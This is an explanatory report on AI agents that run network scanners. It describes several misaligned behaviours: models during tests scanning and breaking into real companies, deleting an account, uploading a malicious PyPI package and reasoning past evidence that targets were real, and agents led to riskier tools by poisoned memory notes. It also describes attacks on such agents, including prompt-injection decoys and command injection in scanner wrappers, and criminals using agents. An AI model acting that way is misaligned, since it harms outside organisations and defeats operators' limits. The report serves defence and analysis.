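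Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used injections to count attacking agents on the public internet. In about three months, their decoys recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts, of which eight appeared to come from language-model agents. At least one of the eight replied so slowly that it was probably a person. The method could detect only agents that followed the injection, and a count from 2024 does not show how common such agents are today.

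By November 2026, members of both the Mantis and the counting teams had moved away from prompt injection. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found prompt injection unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. It also alerts the agent to the trap. The researchers' new decoys offer something useful to the agent, such as login keys, but ask for information first. One decoy asks the agent to name its model as part of connecting and then to write short work records. Software compares the style of these records with samples from known models. The researchers identified the correct model out of 15 in 90–92% of runs, using the stated name when it was plausible and the writing style otherwise.

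When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the models did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of identifying them by name fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy based on writing style barely changed, from 81% to 77%. The researchers study attackers, but a hostile machine could use the same method to identify the model behind a company's scanning agent. The agent would have to send the machine free text, which the logistics company's wrapper doesn't allow.

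Attackers can also teach their agents to avoid decoys. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that decide whether to continue or move on when they suspect a honeypot, which lets them spend their budget on real targets. If a decoy puts off such an agent, the decoy is protected, but the agent has more time to attack the machines next to it.

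### Keeping scanned text apart from instructions

The most common defence for a scanning agent is to mark scanned text as data. AI-Infra-Guard has done this since release 4.1.9. It puts the content of files and tools in a clearly delimited block and tells the model to analyse the block but never follow commands in it. The developers told Help Net Security that this significantly reduces simple and moderate injections, but that "it's a mitigation, not a formal guarantee".

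Their caution seems right. Spotlighting, which is much the same method, still left an unsafe action in 18% of attack runs in NetInjectBench, and in 49% of those with Qwen2.5-7B. CAI also marked server replies as data when Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning attacked it. They believe the model took the markers as a sign that the content was trustworthy, but they report no comparison without markers. A simpler explanation may be that some of their pages imitated the marker that ends a tool's output, so the rest of the page appeared to lie outside the block. A program can make such imitation harder by using a new random marker for each scan.

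Keeping the text away from the model altogether is safer. AI-Infra-Guard compares version numbers with known CVEs in ordinary code and uses a model only for tasks that need interpretation, such as judging whether a skill is malicious. An instruction in a banner has no effect on the comparison, although a false version number does. Passing on only approved fields, which the logistics company might do to protect passwords, also helps. But the wrapper would have to check each field's content as well as its name, because a field called "version" can hold a whole sentence. A strict check would reject unusual but genuine versions such as llama.cpp's "b7824", so the wrapper should report rejected values as unreadable instead of dropping them.

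Some questions can't be answered from a version number, such as what an unknown web page is for. The company could give the page to a second model that has no tools and must choose from a fixed list, such as "login page", "error message" or "unclear". An injection could still cause a wrong choice, but it couldn't add a sentence to the main model's input. Dziemian and colleagues recommend this general kind of design, which keeps untrusted text from controlling what the agent does, because some of their attacks worked on many models with hardly any changes.

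None of this fully protects against a false all-clear. A policy gate checks tool calls, and if the model wrongly tells the accountant that her system is safe, there is no call to check. Help Net Security advises defenders to treat a clean result from AI-Infra-Guard as one piece of evidence about a suspicious server, not as clearance. For known flaws, the logistics company's scanning server can also open a ticket for every match that scores 9.0 or more, regardless of the model's conclusion. The finance-systems team then hears about the flaw even if text in a banner leads the model to report it as fixed.

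## Security flaws in the software that connects scanners to agents

A wrapper can give an attacker control of the machine it runs on, even if the scanner has no flaws. The wrapper uses text written by a model to run the scanner, and a mistake in how it handles that text can cause other programs to run too.

### From a model's arguments to a program run

When a model calls a scan, the wrapper can start the scanner in two ways.

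The quick way to run a scanner is to join the model's arguments, such as a machine name, into one line of text and pass it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. In a shell, some characters end one command and start another. If the machine name contains such a character followed by a second command, the shell runs the scanner and then the second command. This flaw, called command injection, resembles prompt injection because the shell cannot distinguish the developer's text from the rest of the line.

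It is safer to have the operating system start the scanner directly and pass each argument separately. No shell interprets the text, so the special characters have no effect. The scanner receives the whole text as one machine name, fails to find it and reports an error.

A wrapper that passes arguments to the scanner separately still needs to check them. The scanner may treat a value that looks like an option as an option, so a wrapper built for ordinary scans could end up guessing passwords. The wrapper has to check that any machine name is validly formed and that every option is on a short approved list.

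The harmful argument can come from someone who connects to the server directly, from a user of the agent, or from a prompt injection in an earlier scan result. A model could also break a command by accident, because web addresses often contain an ampersand, which shells treat as a special character.

### HexStrike AI

The best-known case is in HexStrike AI, which puts many security tools behind one MCP server. *CVE-2025-35028* (2025), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), describes how the server built commands from its arguments without checking them. An attacker could add a command to the field for extra Nmap options, and the server would run it with its own privileges, typically those of root, the account with full control of a Linux machine. AHA! demonstrated the flaw by sending requests straight to the server, bypassing any model that might have refused them.

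AHA! estimated the severity at 9.1 out of 10 for the default setup, which has no login. The open-source version of AI-Infra-Guard has no login either. The estimate assumes that an attack can't make the machine unavailable, which seems too generous because root access is enough to shut it down. The same formula gives 9.8 if loss of availability is included. However, the attacker must be able to reach the server over a network. AHA! describes allowing network access as the normal way to run the server, but one that accepts connections only from its own machine is much less exposed.

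The group reported the flaw to the developer on 1 October 2025, sent a reminder on 20 November and published on 30 November. Its timeline lists no reply. NVD's *CVE-2025-35028 Detail* (2025), last changed in April 2026, links to no patch, and vuln.today's *CVE-2025-35028* states that the vendor has not released one. Developers had made more than a thousand copies of the project by the time of the disclosure, and any of them may contain the flaw. One later copy, described in Glama's *Hexstrike 7 PL*, adds command validation, request rate limits and optional API keys.

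### An Nmap server with conflicting severity scores

The second case is a small MCP server that runs only Nmap. Chen (2026) reported in *Submit #763773* that the server built its commands in the same unsafe way, which let an attacker run any command with the server's privileges. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-3484* (2026) collects the published scores. VulDB, the vulnerability database that accepted Chen's report, scored the flaw under four versions of CVSS. The table gives VulDB's scores under the two newest versions and the NVD's single score.

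| Who scored it | CVSS version | Assumed impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDB | 4.0 | Low | 5.3 (medium) |
| VulDB | 3.1 | Low | 6.3 (medium) |
| NVD | 3.1 | High | 8.8 (high) |

VulDB and the NVD agree that the attack comes over the network, is easy to carry out, requires an account with few privileges and needs no action from another user. But VulDB assumes a limited effect on the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, while the NVD assumes a high effect on all three, which accounts for the gap between 6.3 and 8.8. The gap between 5.3 and 6.3 comes only from the change of formula between CVSS versions.

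The damage depends on which account runs the server. If it is root, the NVD's assumption is clearly right. VulDB's assumption would fit a server running in a locked-down account with access to nothing valuable, which is unusual for a scanner. A company that rushes to fix only flaws scoring 7.0 or higher would treat this one as urgent or not depending on which database its scanner uses.

The developer published a patch in March. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-3484*, an AI-generated summary, the patched server starts Nmap without a shell, passes the arguments separately and accepts only approved options. But CIRCL's *GHSA-XC68-RRQC-QGQ3* (2026) lists no fixed version of the downloadable package, so someone who installs the package instead of the current source code may still get the flaw. Wiz also reports that the owner archived the project on 1 June with a warning about prompt injection. The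 patch doesn't address that problem, because injected instructions can still cause a well-formed scan of the wrong machine.

### Why a scanning server is worth attacking

The same flaw would usually matter less in a weather tool. The logistics company's scanning server can reach machines that the firewall hides from office laptops, and an attacker who can run commands on the server can reach them too. Some Nmap scans need special privileges to send custom network packets, and the easiest way to grant them is to run everything as root. The server may also hold administrator credentials for the machines it scans.

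Saved scan results make a server more useful to an intruder. According to Glama's *nmap mcp* entry, which describes a different Nmap server, that server saves every result to disk and can retrieve it in a later session. Engineers can use the saved results to compare scans, but an intruder can also use them to find weak machines without sending any probes. Security teams often configure their alarms to ignore the scanner's traffic, so an intruder who scans from that server may also go unnoticed.

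### A search of 39,884 repositories

In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) automatically searched 39,884 public MCP server repositories for command injection and two related flaws. In one, an argument makes the server fetch an address of the attacker's choice. In the other, an argument makes it open a file outside the permitted folder.

VIPER-MCP first reads the code without running it. It checks whether each tool argument can reach a dangerous function, such as one that starts a program, without passing a suitable check. It then identifies the tool that each suspicious path belongs to.

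Next, VIPER-MCP tests whether an attacker could exploit the path just by writing text that an agent reads. It starts the server, monitors the dangerous functions, and has a language model write prompts in four styles. An agent receives each prompt and decides for itself which tool to call. VIPER-MCP then ranks the prompts to choose which one to improve:

priority = T + A − p − q

T and A are scores from 0 to 10. T measures how close the agent came to calling the right tool, and A measures how far the harmful argument got. The penalty p grows by 0.5 each time VIPER-MCP reuses the same prompt, and q grows by 0.5 each time it reuses any prompt aimed at the same flaw. The penalties stop the search from getting stuck on one promising prompt. VIPER-MCP rewrites the request around the argument if the agent chose the wrong tool, and changes the argument if the tool was right but the argument failed.

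Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. They counted a flaw only if the attack had a visible effect, such as creating a file. About half of the flaws on their list of assigned CVEs are command injections.

The search found one flaw per 376 repositories, but it covered only three kinds of flaw and could test only servers that it managed to start. In a separate test, VIPER-MCP found flaws in 120 of 130 servers known to have them. This overstates its detection rate, because 67 of those servers were included only because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws. If it found all 67 again, it caught 53 of the other 63, or 84%. It raised no false alarms on 130 clean servers. A Cisco scanner that judges servers mainly by their tool descriptions missed 95 of the 130 flawed servers, probably because a description rarely shows how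 the wrapper starts a program.

Public records describe command injection in wrappers for two security tools: Semgrep, which looks for flaws in source code, and dnstwist, which finds lookalike web domains. GitLab's *CVE-2026-7446* (2026) gives version 1.0.1 as the fix for the Semgrep wrapper. VulDB's *Submit #804027* reports that the dnstwist wrapper joined its arguments into one shell command. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting @burtthecoder/mcp-dnstwist package* (2026) lists no fixed version.

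Models sometimes hindered the attacks by accident. In one case, the agent kept "correcting" the strange characters in a file path, and VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to produce a working attack. But the choice of model gave little protection. With GPT-5.4-mini writing the attacks, VIPER-MCP succeeded against 83 to 88 of the 130 flawed servers, depending on which of five models played the agent. One of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5, nearly always refused to write the attacks itself, but as the agent it still let them through on 83 servers. None of the five is a leading model today, so leading models may resist better.

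### A scanner that ran what it was meant to judge

Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, checks the MCP servers and skills installed on a computer for signs of attack. An MCP configuration file lists the command that starts each local server, and Agent Scan ran those commands to get the servers' tool descriptions. An attacker could therefore put a malicious command directly in the file instead of hiding it inside an argument, and a developer who scanned the file to check whether it was safe would run the command.

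*Execute First, Ask Never* describes a flaw in Agent Scan that Santilli reported to Snyk in February 2026. Version 0.4.3 ran the commands for starting servers without showing them or asking for consent, and it hid their output by default. In Santilli's test, Agent Scan ran the attacker's command and then reported only that it couldn't start the server.

According to Santilli, Snyk reproduced the problem but closed the report on 15 April as an accepted risk, comparing it to the way its main command-line tool runs build software. Santilli, a former Snyk employee, objected that people use Agent Scan because they don't yet trust the file. Snyk reopened the report the next day and promised a consent prompt, visible output and clearer documentation. Checkmarx's *MCP Configuration Poisoning* describes an independent discovery of the same flaw and lists version 0.5.0 as the fix.

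Agent Scan still runs the commands, because Snyk considers this necessary for retrieving the tool descriptions. By default, it now shows the user each command and asks before running it. Snyk's documentation also warns about this and recommends scanning untrusted files in an isolated environment. In automated pipelines, where nobody can answer the prompt, users have to turn it off with an option whose name begins with "dangerously".

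Santilli is right that this was a vulnerability, and the prompt only partly solves it, because users must make a judgement they ran the scanner to get help with. Santilli would prefer that the scanner only read the file by default. That would be safer, but it would miss a malicious tool description that appears only once the server is running. Running the server in a disposable environment with no credentials allows the full check at much less risk.

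### What each remedy prevents

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No shell | An argument that starts a second program | An argument that switches on an unwanted option |
| Argument validation | Unwanted options and targets outside the scope | Permitted scans requested for a bad reason |
| Low privileges | Control of the whole machine after a break-in | Everything the scanner's own account can read, including its stored logins |
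| Authentication | Calls from strangers | Misuse by staff, or by an agent that follows injected text |
| Isolation | Attacks on unrelated systems from the scanning server | Attacks on the machines it has to scan |

Sun and colleagues consider passing arguments separately the strongest of the defences they saw in code, because there is then no shell to run an injected command. Deleting dangerous characters is weaker, since the developer has to think of all of them. Validation works best when the wrapper accepts very little, for example only an identifier from the inventory.

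Scanners don't always need root to run privileged scans. The Nmap server listed on Glama includes instructions for granting only the network access these scans need. It also rejects targets outside approved address ranges before Nmap starts.

Requiring a login would have stopped strangers from exploiting HexStrike AI's flaw and from using many of the 687 public tools that appeared to run commands for anyone. It would protect the Nmap server less, because the published scores there are based on an attacker who already has an account.

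A scanner is harder to isolate than most software because it needs to reach other machines. The company can still limit the server's connections to the machines in scope and store old results and unneeded credentials elsewhere. Isolation matters most for a tool like Agent Scan, because the attacker supplies the whole command rather than an argument that could be kept separate from it.

A company that depends on an unpatched wrapper can reduce the risk without changing the wrapper's code by putting a proxy with a login in front of the server, running the server under a restricted account and confining it to its own part of the network. An employee with a login could still exploit the flaw, so the company should replace the wrapper when it can.

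## Agents that scan beyond what was authorised

An agent can run an unauthorised scan simply because it is wrong about what it is allowed to scan, even if its software has no flaws and nobody is attacking it. In 2026, models from four AI companies broke into real organisations' systems during tests that their developers believed took place in a simulation.

### What an authorisation covers

Permission to scan a machine has to come from someone entitled to give it, normally the machine's owner rather than the agent's user. NIST's manual advises testers to agree on written rules of engagement before they start. The rules for the logistics company's invoicing machine might read as follows.

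| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who permits the scan? | The head of the finance-systems team, and the hosting firm if the company rents the machine |
| Which systems? | "invoices-02", but not the systems it connects to |
| When? | Weekday evenings, except in the last three days of the month |
| Which probes? | Ordinary scans only |
| When must it stop? | If the service slows down, or the machine turns out to belong to someone else |

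A scan is unauthorised if it breaks any one of these rules. An agent that switches to the intrusive scan because the ordinary one failed has exceeded its scope, even if it scans the right machine. In ToolPrivBench, models often switched to more powerful tools in this way.

### Leaving scope by mistake

Many out-of-scope scans start with an ambiguous request. If an accountant asks an agent whether "any of our systems" have a flaw, "our" could include the warehouse software that a supplier runs on its own servers. A human tester would probably ask what she meant, but an agent may choose the broadest reading because it gives the most complete answer.

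The target can also change after someone has approved it. The invoicing website might redirect visitors to a payment company's login page, and a scanner that follows the redirect then tests the payment company. Cloud providers reuse addresses, so an address in an eight-month-old inventory record may now belong to another customer. Shared hosting puts several businesses' websites on one machine, so a scan that one business approved can crash all the others' sites.

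Human testers also scan outside the authorised scope by mistake, but an agent can do so faster, and it can choose its next target from the results of the last scan without anyone checking the choice. It may also mistake a real target for a simulated one, which was a factor in several of this year's incidents.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope, and the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released models.

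Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session attacking the simulated target. It then looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It scanned the real company's service, downloaded user records and deleted an account. In its reasoning, the model described the website as real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and the model could reach the site from its own machine.

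Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), describes an internal research model that lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was a replica, and then scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into them. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but this was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

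An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by assigning the target an address that another machine was using. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. After further failed attempts to solve the exercise, it broke into an outside machine and collected more logins.

The fourth model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into a security company's database.

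### The evidence the models discounted

Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. Its researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in about 1% of its actions. At one point it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that the internet was probably simulated.

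The researchers also replayed parts of the sessions with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that possibility, but didn't significantly change its actions. It abandoned its planned upload route only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the replays.

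Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real, so for this model the question was permission.

| Text added to the session | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still interacted with the real target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A banner on the website stating that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

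These results suggest that an operator should tell a scanning agent what it may scan, even when it is obvious that the machines are real, but the effect wears off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before an action, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A scanning task can take hundreds of turns, so a scope written once at the start offers little protection unless software also checks every call.

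### Anthropic's revised judgement

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think that everything they could reach was simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September and now attributes the models' behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to attack anything.

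We find the later judgement more convincing. The misconfiguration was necessary for all four incidents, but it can't explain why a model would delete an account on a website it had called real. Anthropic's researchers were assessing their own company's models, though their second conclusion was less flattering.

The incidents also suggest a simple precaution, which is to let an agent give up on an impossible task. When the researchers gave the internal research model a working way to do this without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The logistics company should likewise tell its assistant that "I couldn't scan this machine" is an acceptable answer.

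Newer models take harmful actions less often, but still too often to be relied on. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Incidents at other companies

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that stating the scope isn't always enough to keep agents within it. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI's prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it hadn't told them what else they could use it for. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the finding that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122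 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The Anthropic incidents took place in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the trouble to a single scenario in which the fictional company's name matched a real domain. The instructions gave the simulated target's internal addresses, and most models kept to them, but a few attacked the real domain instead. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, which made the incidents hard to spot in logs full of intended attacks. One critic told The Record that an outside reader could not check anything in Irregular's account.

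Meta's model, Muse Spark, exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Meta confirmed the case on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Its spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access, according to a CNN report quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

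Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. In Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, says the model thought all three websites were within the scope of its test and stopped hacking in each case. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two.

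Google disclosed the incident only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google argued that the incident didn't warrant disclosure because the model did no damage, and compared it to a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to find its flaws. That comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty gives testers permission in advance and usually lists which systems they may test.

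Scanning had a documented part in only some of these cases.

| Model and incident | Scanning or reconnaissance described |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, company with a similar name | A scan of the real company's service |
| Anthropic's research model, neighbouring machines | A scan of roughly 9,000 targets |
| Early Opus 4.6, outside machine | No scan mentioned |
| Mythos 5, PyPI package | No scan of outside systems mentioned |
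| Muse Spark, another company | None mentioned |
| Gemini, three companies | Web searches for the target's name, but no scan mentioned |
| OpenAI model at Irregular, real website | None mentioned |

Models in Irregular's scenario were told to start with reconnaissance of the fictional company's assets, but those that attacked the real domain may not all have scanned it first.

### False memories that favour the scanner

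An attacker can also push an agent out of scope by changing its memory. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that save notes from past tasks and look them up before choosing a tool. The attacker adds three false notes, written as a technical fact, a report of a past incident and a company policy. The notes contain no instructions, but together they suggest that the safer tool is inadequate and that experience favours the riskier one.

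To pick promising notes, the attacker tests each one on a private copy of an agent and computes a score:

U(m) = (1/n) × Σ P(risky tool | qᵢ, m)

Here, m is the note after the agent's memory software has rewritten it, qᵢ is one of n sample requests, and P is the probability that the copy chooses the risky tool. The attacker keeps the highest-scoring notes and rewords them so that the agent's memory search is more likely to find them.

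One of the nine test scenarios involves monitoring a website. The safe tool measures the site's performance, and the risky one is a web vulnerability scanner. Zhang and colleagues report results for this scenario only in combination with two others that don't involve scanning. Across the three scenarios, the ten models chose the risky tool in 70.1% to 85.9% of tasks, depending on the model.

They also don't report how often agents with unaltered memories choose the scanner, so some models may have chosen it anyway. That choice would sometimes have been reasonable, since the sample request for this scenario has a user asking for a check of "my website" for performance or security problems. The experiments ended once the agent chose a tool, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, are no longer current.

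The attack doesn't require access to the memory database. Planting the notes through ordinary conversation instead lowered the success rate by only 9.9 points on average. If the logistics company's assistant shares notes between users, one employee could plant a false policy that affects another's scan. In one test, using a separate language model to check each note before the agent saved it lowered the success rate from 78.6% to 54.9%. The company should keep its real scanning rules on the server, where a note can't change them.

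### Unauthorised scanning in US law

Zhang and colleagues list unauthorised computer access among the risks of running the scanner. Whether a scan breaks the law depends on the country and on what the scan does.

The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Other parts of the law cover damage. The act doesn't mention port scans or define "access" or "without authorization", so courts have had to decide what it covers.

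US court decisions are somewhat reassuring for people who run ordinary scans. In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court in Georgia found that a contractor's port scan had caused no damage under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even though another firm had spent time investigating it. Congress has since allowed victims to count the cost of responding to an offence as a loss, which makes the case a weaker guide. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that collecting data from public web pages is probably not access without authorisation. Reading a public server's banner looks similar, but guessing a password does not, because the login exists to keep people out.

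Inside a company, it is unclear whether a written rule is enough to make a scan illegal. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse access they are entitled to. The court left open whether a policy can put something off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether employees exceed their authorised access by scanning the personnel server when only company policy forbids it.

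### Unauthorised scanning in UK law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader in that an attempt to gain access doesn't have to succeed or cause damage to be an offence. A person commits the offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if they know that the access is unauthorised. Sending a probe is clearly a "function", so a dispute about an ordinary scan would probably be about whether the person intended to gain access and whether the owner had implicitly consented to such connections.

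In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court accepted that a company with an email server consents to receiving ordinary email, but not to a flood of email meant to disrupt it. By similar reasoning, the owner of a public web server may consent to a few connections that check its version, but it is much harder to argue that the owner has consented to a test that may crash the service.

Scanning a system without authorisation can be a crime even when the intent is good. In 2005, a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, for probing a charity's donation website. He had donated through the site and wanted to check that it wasn't a fraud.

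### Who answers for an agent's scan

Neither law was written with autonomous agents in mind. The main offences depend on what a person intended or knew, and an agent can't be tried. Someone who tells an agent to break into a competitor's server can be guilty just as if they had typed the commands. The accountant who asked an innocent question had no such intent, even if the agent went on to scan the wrong company.

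The logistics company's position is less certain. A single accidental scan would be difficult to prosecute because nobody at the company meant it to happen. But if the IT department knew that the assistant kept scanning a supplier's machines and left it running, a prosecutor could argue that the later scans were intentional. The supplier could also sue for its losses, and the company is the most obvious defendant because it set up the assistant and chose its tools.

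Suing the model provider under the US act would be harder, because it rules out claims for negligent software design. Other claims, such as breach of contract or ordinary negligence, might still be possible.

Some politicians want rules that don't depend on intent. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". The letter calls for federal standards for testing and containing models, and a duty to disclose incidents.

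### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Union already has rules for model developers. In October, the Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The request to OpenAI concerns a separate July incident in which its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The office asked because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. It also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU.

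According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, although the decision could slip to January. It had opened none as of 6 December. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

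The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research, since both sets of incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such research. The Commission's inquiries concern the duties of companies that develop models. Whatever it decides, a business whose assistant scans the wrong machine would still have to answer to the machine's owner under ordinary computer-crime and civil law.

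## Attackers who give scanners to agents

Some people build scanning agents to break into other people's systems. They could do much of this without a language model, because vulnerability scanners have been free to download for decades. To judge how much an agent adds, we need to know what it did in real attacks. The evidence ranges from boasts on criminal forums to full session logs.

### What an agent adds to a free scanner

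A break-in that starts with a scan involves four kinds of work.

| Work | What attackers already had | What an agent could add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Scanners that cover huge address ranges, and search engines such as FOFA | Writing the searches |
| Interpreting results | Severity scores and lists of CVEs | Explaining an unfamiliar product, or spotting a likely false positive |
| Choosing what to try | Experience and published guides | A plan that changes as results come in |
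| Breaking in | Public exploit programs for many known flaws | Repairing an exploit that fails, or writing a new one |

We expect an agent to help attackers least with finding targets, which was already largely automatic. An unskilled attacker was more likely to get stuck afterwards, with a list of a thousand possible flaws and no idea which were real or worth the effort. An agent can work through such a list for days and pursue many targets at once.

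### HexStrike AI and the Citrix flaws

HexStrike AI, whose own server had a command injection flaw, connects models such as Claude and GPT to more than 150 security tools through MCP. According to SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025), it turns plain-language requests into sequences of tool calls and retries steps that fail. It also has more than a dozen specialised agents, including some for developing exploits. Most of the tools are familiar programs, and Cybernews' *New era begins* lists Nmap and the password cracker John the Ripper among them. HexStrike AI mainly saves users from having to learn each program's options and carry results from one program to the next.

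*Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (Check Point Research, 2025) describes attackers trying to use Hexstrike-AI against new flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a device that manages traffic to a company's applications. The attackers claimed the tool cut the time needed to exploit the flaws from days or weeks to under ten minutes.

The evidence for this was weak. It consisted largely of screenshots of posts by people whom iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* calls "alleged threat actors", and people on criminal forums have reasons to exaggerate. Attackers were already exploiting the most serious of the three flaws when Citrix disclosed it on 26 August 2025, so break-ins through that flaw don't show that HexStrike AI worked. The timing is also unclear. Check Point Research places the forum posts within hours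 of the tool's release, but SC Media dates the current version to about a week before Citrix disclosed the flaws.

Later accounts left out the uncertainty. The OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports the break-ins as fact, though it cites news stories about the same forum posts.

Better evidence of criminal use came in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected China-linked attacker who used HexStrike AI and a similar framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike AI kept a record of the targets' exposed systems and chose the next reconnaissance tool based on its findings. Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. Google's researchers mention no break-in,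 so this case shows agents finding and interpreting weaknesses but not exploiting them.

### The FortiGate campaign

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker scanned the internet for the firewalls' management pages and tried commonly reused passwords on accounts that didn't require a second factor. Amazon's investigators saw no exploitation of FortiGate vulnerabilities.

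A scanner and a list of passwords would have been enough for that first step, and AI made more difference afterwards. The firewalls' configuration files contained recoverable passwords and a description of the network behind each device, and the attacker used AI-written scripts to extract both. Once inside a network, the attacker ran another program, apparently also written by AI, that combined a port scanner with the open-source vulnerability scanner Nuclei to produce a ranked list of targets. In several organisations, the attacker obtained the complete database of employees' login credentials.

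The attacker also asked commercial models what to try next. In one case, they gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines. The models' commands were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when conditions differed from the plan. Attempts at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks mostly failed, which the attacker blamed in their notes on patched services and closed ports. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

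The best-known component of the campaign, a custom MCP server called ARXON, doesn't appear in Amazon's post. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes it, crediting an investigation by the security company Hunt.io. ARXON passed reconnaissance results to DeepSeek and Claude, which returned attack plans and ranked the targets. CodexCG (2026) instead credits the blog Cyber and Ramen with analysing the attacker's exposed server and identifying the two models. Both accounts are second-hand, and the investigations they cite may overlap. CodexCG adds that the attacker sometimes set up Claude's coding agent to run attack tools without asking for approval.

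CyberInsider also mentions scripts linked to a 2019 Fortinet flaw, which the attacker probably used to decrypt stored passwords. Amazon's statement about vulnerabilities therefore seems to cover how the attacker got into the firewalls, but not everything the attacker did next.

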